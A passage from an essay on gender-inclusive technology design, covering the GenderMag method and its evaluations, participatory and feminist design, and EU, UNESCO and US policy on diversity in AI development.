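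But they seemed to get worse at predicting its next move. The list showed the best options from the *previous* turn, and people relied on it too much. At one point, 20 of the 34 people with the old version predicted the right square, compared with eight of the 35 with the new one. The gain in understanding is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers used a one-sided statistical test, which checks only for improvement. They justified this choice by noting that all earlier studies of GenderMag had found benefits. With the usual two-sided test, the overall gain would not be statistically significant.

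Mostly male teams can use the method. Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2025), in *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs*, followed three AI teams made up of nine men and four women. The teams found 83 places where the AI's output would put some users at a disadvantage, and their fixes covered 47. One team was improving a tool that warns grape growers of damaging cold, and the tool's charts assumed some comfort with mathematics. The results suggest that men can also spot what women will find difficult, though the teams themselves decided what counted as a problem.

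Because time is a common obstacle, Afroz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Apply-&lt;x&gt;Mag*, built a tool in which a language model does the checking from screenshots. It can also apply related methods, including one based on social class. In tests on seven products, people using the same methods accepted 90–99% of the problems the tool reported, and it found 82–89% of the problems they found. Agreement with human analysts is a limited standard, since the analysts at Microsoft Academic missed the icon that held up some of its users.

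### Is Abby a stereotype?

Rommes, Bath and Maass report a complaint that checklists for gender-friendly design reinforce the division between women and men that they are meant to weaken. GenderMag's defenders reply that analysts consider only users' traits, not their gender. Hamid and colleagues' findings support them, because a third of the women were more like the persona Tim than the persona Abi, and 43% of the men were more like Abi. At Microsoft Academic, only three of the 20 participants completely matched either persona, so separate "pink" and "blue" versions would not have fully suited the other 17.

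The names of GenderMag's personas can still lead a team to think of caution as female. More seriously, the method's questions start from a task the company has already chosen. With well-labelled switches and clear feedback, the smart house of the 1980s could have passed a GenderMag review even though it did not do the laundry.

### Letting users in earlier

Participatory design tries to give future users a part in those earlier decisions. It developed in Scandinavia, where computer scientists worked with trade unions. In the UTOPIA project of the early 1980s, graphic workers helped to design software for laying out newspaper pages, using mock-ups before anybody wrote the code. Working with users in this way leaves less to guesswork than designing for personas does. But somebody still chooses the participants. Cynthia Cockburn's compositors also had a strong say in the new machinery, and they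 used it to keep women out of the trade.

Shaowen Bardzell, a researcher in human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers), proposed a feminist version of the field in 2010. *Searching for Structure*, a recent review of such proposals, sets out her six qualities of a good design:

- Pluralism: it does not assume one universal user.
- Participation: users take part in the process.
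- Advocacy: designers aim at a fairer state of affairs, and question their own views while doing so.
- Ecology: designers consider effects on people and surroundings beyond the user.
- Embodiment: designers treat users as people with bodies and feelings.
- Self-disclosure: the software makes visible what it assumes about its user.

A shop would have the last quality, self-disclosure, if it told customers "we are showing you these because we think you are a woman of about forty" and let them correct it. This would directly remedy a hidden script. Bardzell recognised that advocacy can turn into imposing the designer's politics on everyone. The review also repeats an earlier complaint that frameworks like this give designers too little guidance. Nobody has tested the six qualities the way Google tested its button, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

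Gender analysis in research starts even earlier, when scientists ask whether sex or gender could affect the problem, whom they should study and whether to report results separately by sex or gender. Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, expects this by default in the projects it pays for. The approach doesn't depend on who the scientists are. The link between women inventors and patents on women's health has weakened, and if that is because public grants drew more men into the subject, it gives the approach some indirect support.

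Rommes and colleagues favour changing design methods but warn against expecting too much from them. People use technology in ways that designers never planned, and even the most gender-aware design "may in the end reproduce old or create new societal inequalities". Because so many people affect the outcome, designers' initial good intentions do little to determine it. Developers should therefore keep checking for inequalities after release, as Google could because it had the logs.

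### What the law asks for

The only article of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act that mentions development teams is Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct, which companies have no legal duty to follow. It requires European and national authorities to encourage such codes, which may cover "inclusive and diverse development teams", the participation of people with a stake in the system, and harm to gender equality. Recital 165, an explanatory passage, also mentions "gender balance".

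Voluntary codes with measurable targets let companies experiment without a new burden on small firms, but the companies that most need a code are the least likely to adopt one. Still, the evidence that a team's makeup improves its AI is too thin to justify a legal quota. The Act's binding rules instead cover data. Makers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications, will have to use sufficiently representative data. The rule is meant for products like Amazon's abandoned hiring tool. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

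UNESCO's 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 member states adopted, calls on governments to fund gender action plans and to promote balanced participation in AI research, in research teams and in top management. Campaigners in countries without an AI law can cite it, but it isn't binding. The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

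American policy has moved the other way. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered an end to federal diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. He also revoked a 1965 order that required government contractors to take affirmative action. Contractors and grant recipients must now certify that they run no DEI programme that breaks anti-discrimination law, and a false certification can bring heavy penalties. In February 2026 a federal appeals court lifted an injunction against parts of these orders.

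Supporters of the orders say that an employer who prefers a candidate because of her sex is unfair to the other applicants. American law already forbade that in most cases, so lawful programmes mainly widened the search for candidates or supported people already hired. Critics argue that the orders do not make clear which programmes are illegal, so cautious companies will drop lawful ones too. That would weaken hiring as a remedy far more than the law requires.

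A further order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names DEI as an example of a dogma that developers must not build in. Among its reasons, it cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing rules by March 2026.

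The order rests on a premise that technofeminists share, that developers' outlook can get into a product, but the two sides disagree about which outlook is the problem. Supporters think a government should not pay for political slant, and the popes were a real error caused by somebody's instructions. Critics reply that an official definition of neutrality is itself political, and that companies may stop correcting stereotypes in case a buyer mistakes the correction for ideology. The order's most defensible part lets companies meet some of its demands by disclosing their instructions and test results, which resembles Bardzell's self-disclosure.

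Law can also require a check for bias without mentioning teams or ideology. In 2020 the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had failed in its legal duty to consider equality, because it had not investigated whether its live face-recognition software was biased by race or sex. This duty applies whoever wrote the software, but it only requires the police to consider equality, which leaves room for decisions like the police chiefs' return to a threshold they knew to be biased.

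### Matching the remedy to the fault

If the fault is an unexamined picture of the user, a working method is the best first choice because it directly interrupts the I-methodology. A new recruit may only bring different personal tastes, as the Digital City's founder did. A walk-through as Abby would probably have caught the keys that changed function from one program to the next, but it would not have given more women a modem.

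A narrow test group is the easiest of these problems to correct, because a company can recruit other testers within weeks. Hiring is a less direct fix, since employees know the product too well to have the trouble a new user would. A launch audience is harder to change when the company doesn't control it, as with the mostly male visitors to a technology site. In that case, the fix is up to whoever runs the site, or to investors, who could give its votes less weight.

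When data is unrepresentative, the engineers' experiment suggests improving the data rather than changing the programmers or reminding them about bias. A legal standard is also easiest to write for this problem, because an inspector can count who is in a sample. But a count won't reveal that a program is predicting the wrong thing, as with the American hospitals whose software used the cost of care to represent illness. Catching that takes someone who understands the patients and has the authority to stop the project.

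Design methods don't help much when a product wouldn't be profitable. A company may know exactly what poorer customers need and still have no reason to build it. Grants, public purchasing and legal duties can change that, and the American order on language models shows how quickly a large buyer can change what sellers promise. But a new government can use the same power for opposite ends, so a remedy that relies on public money may last only as long as the government that chose it.
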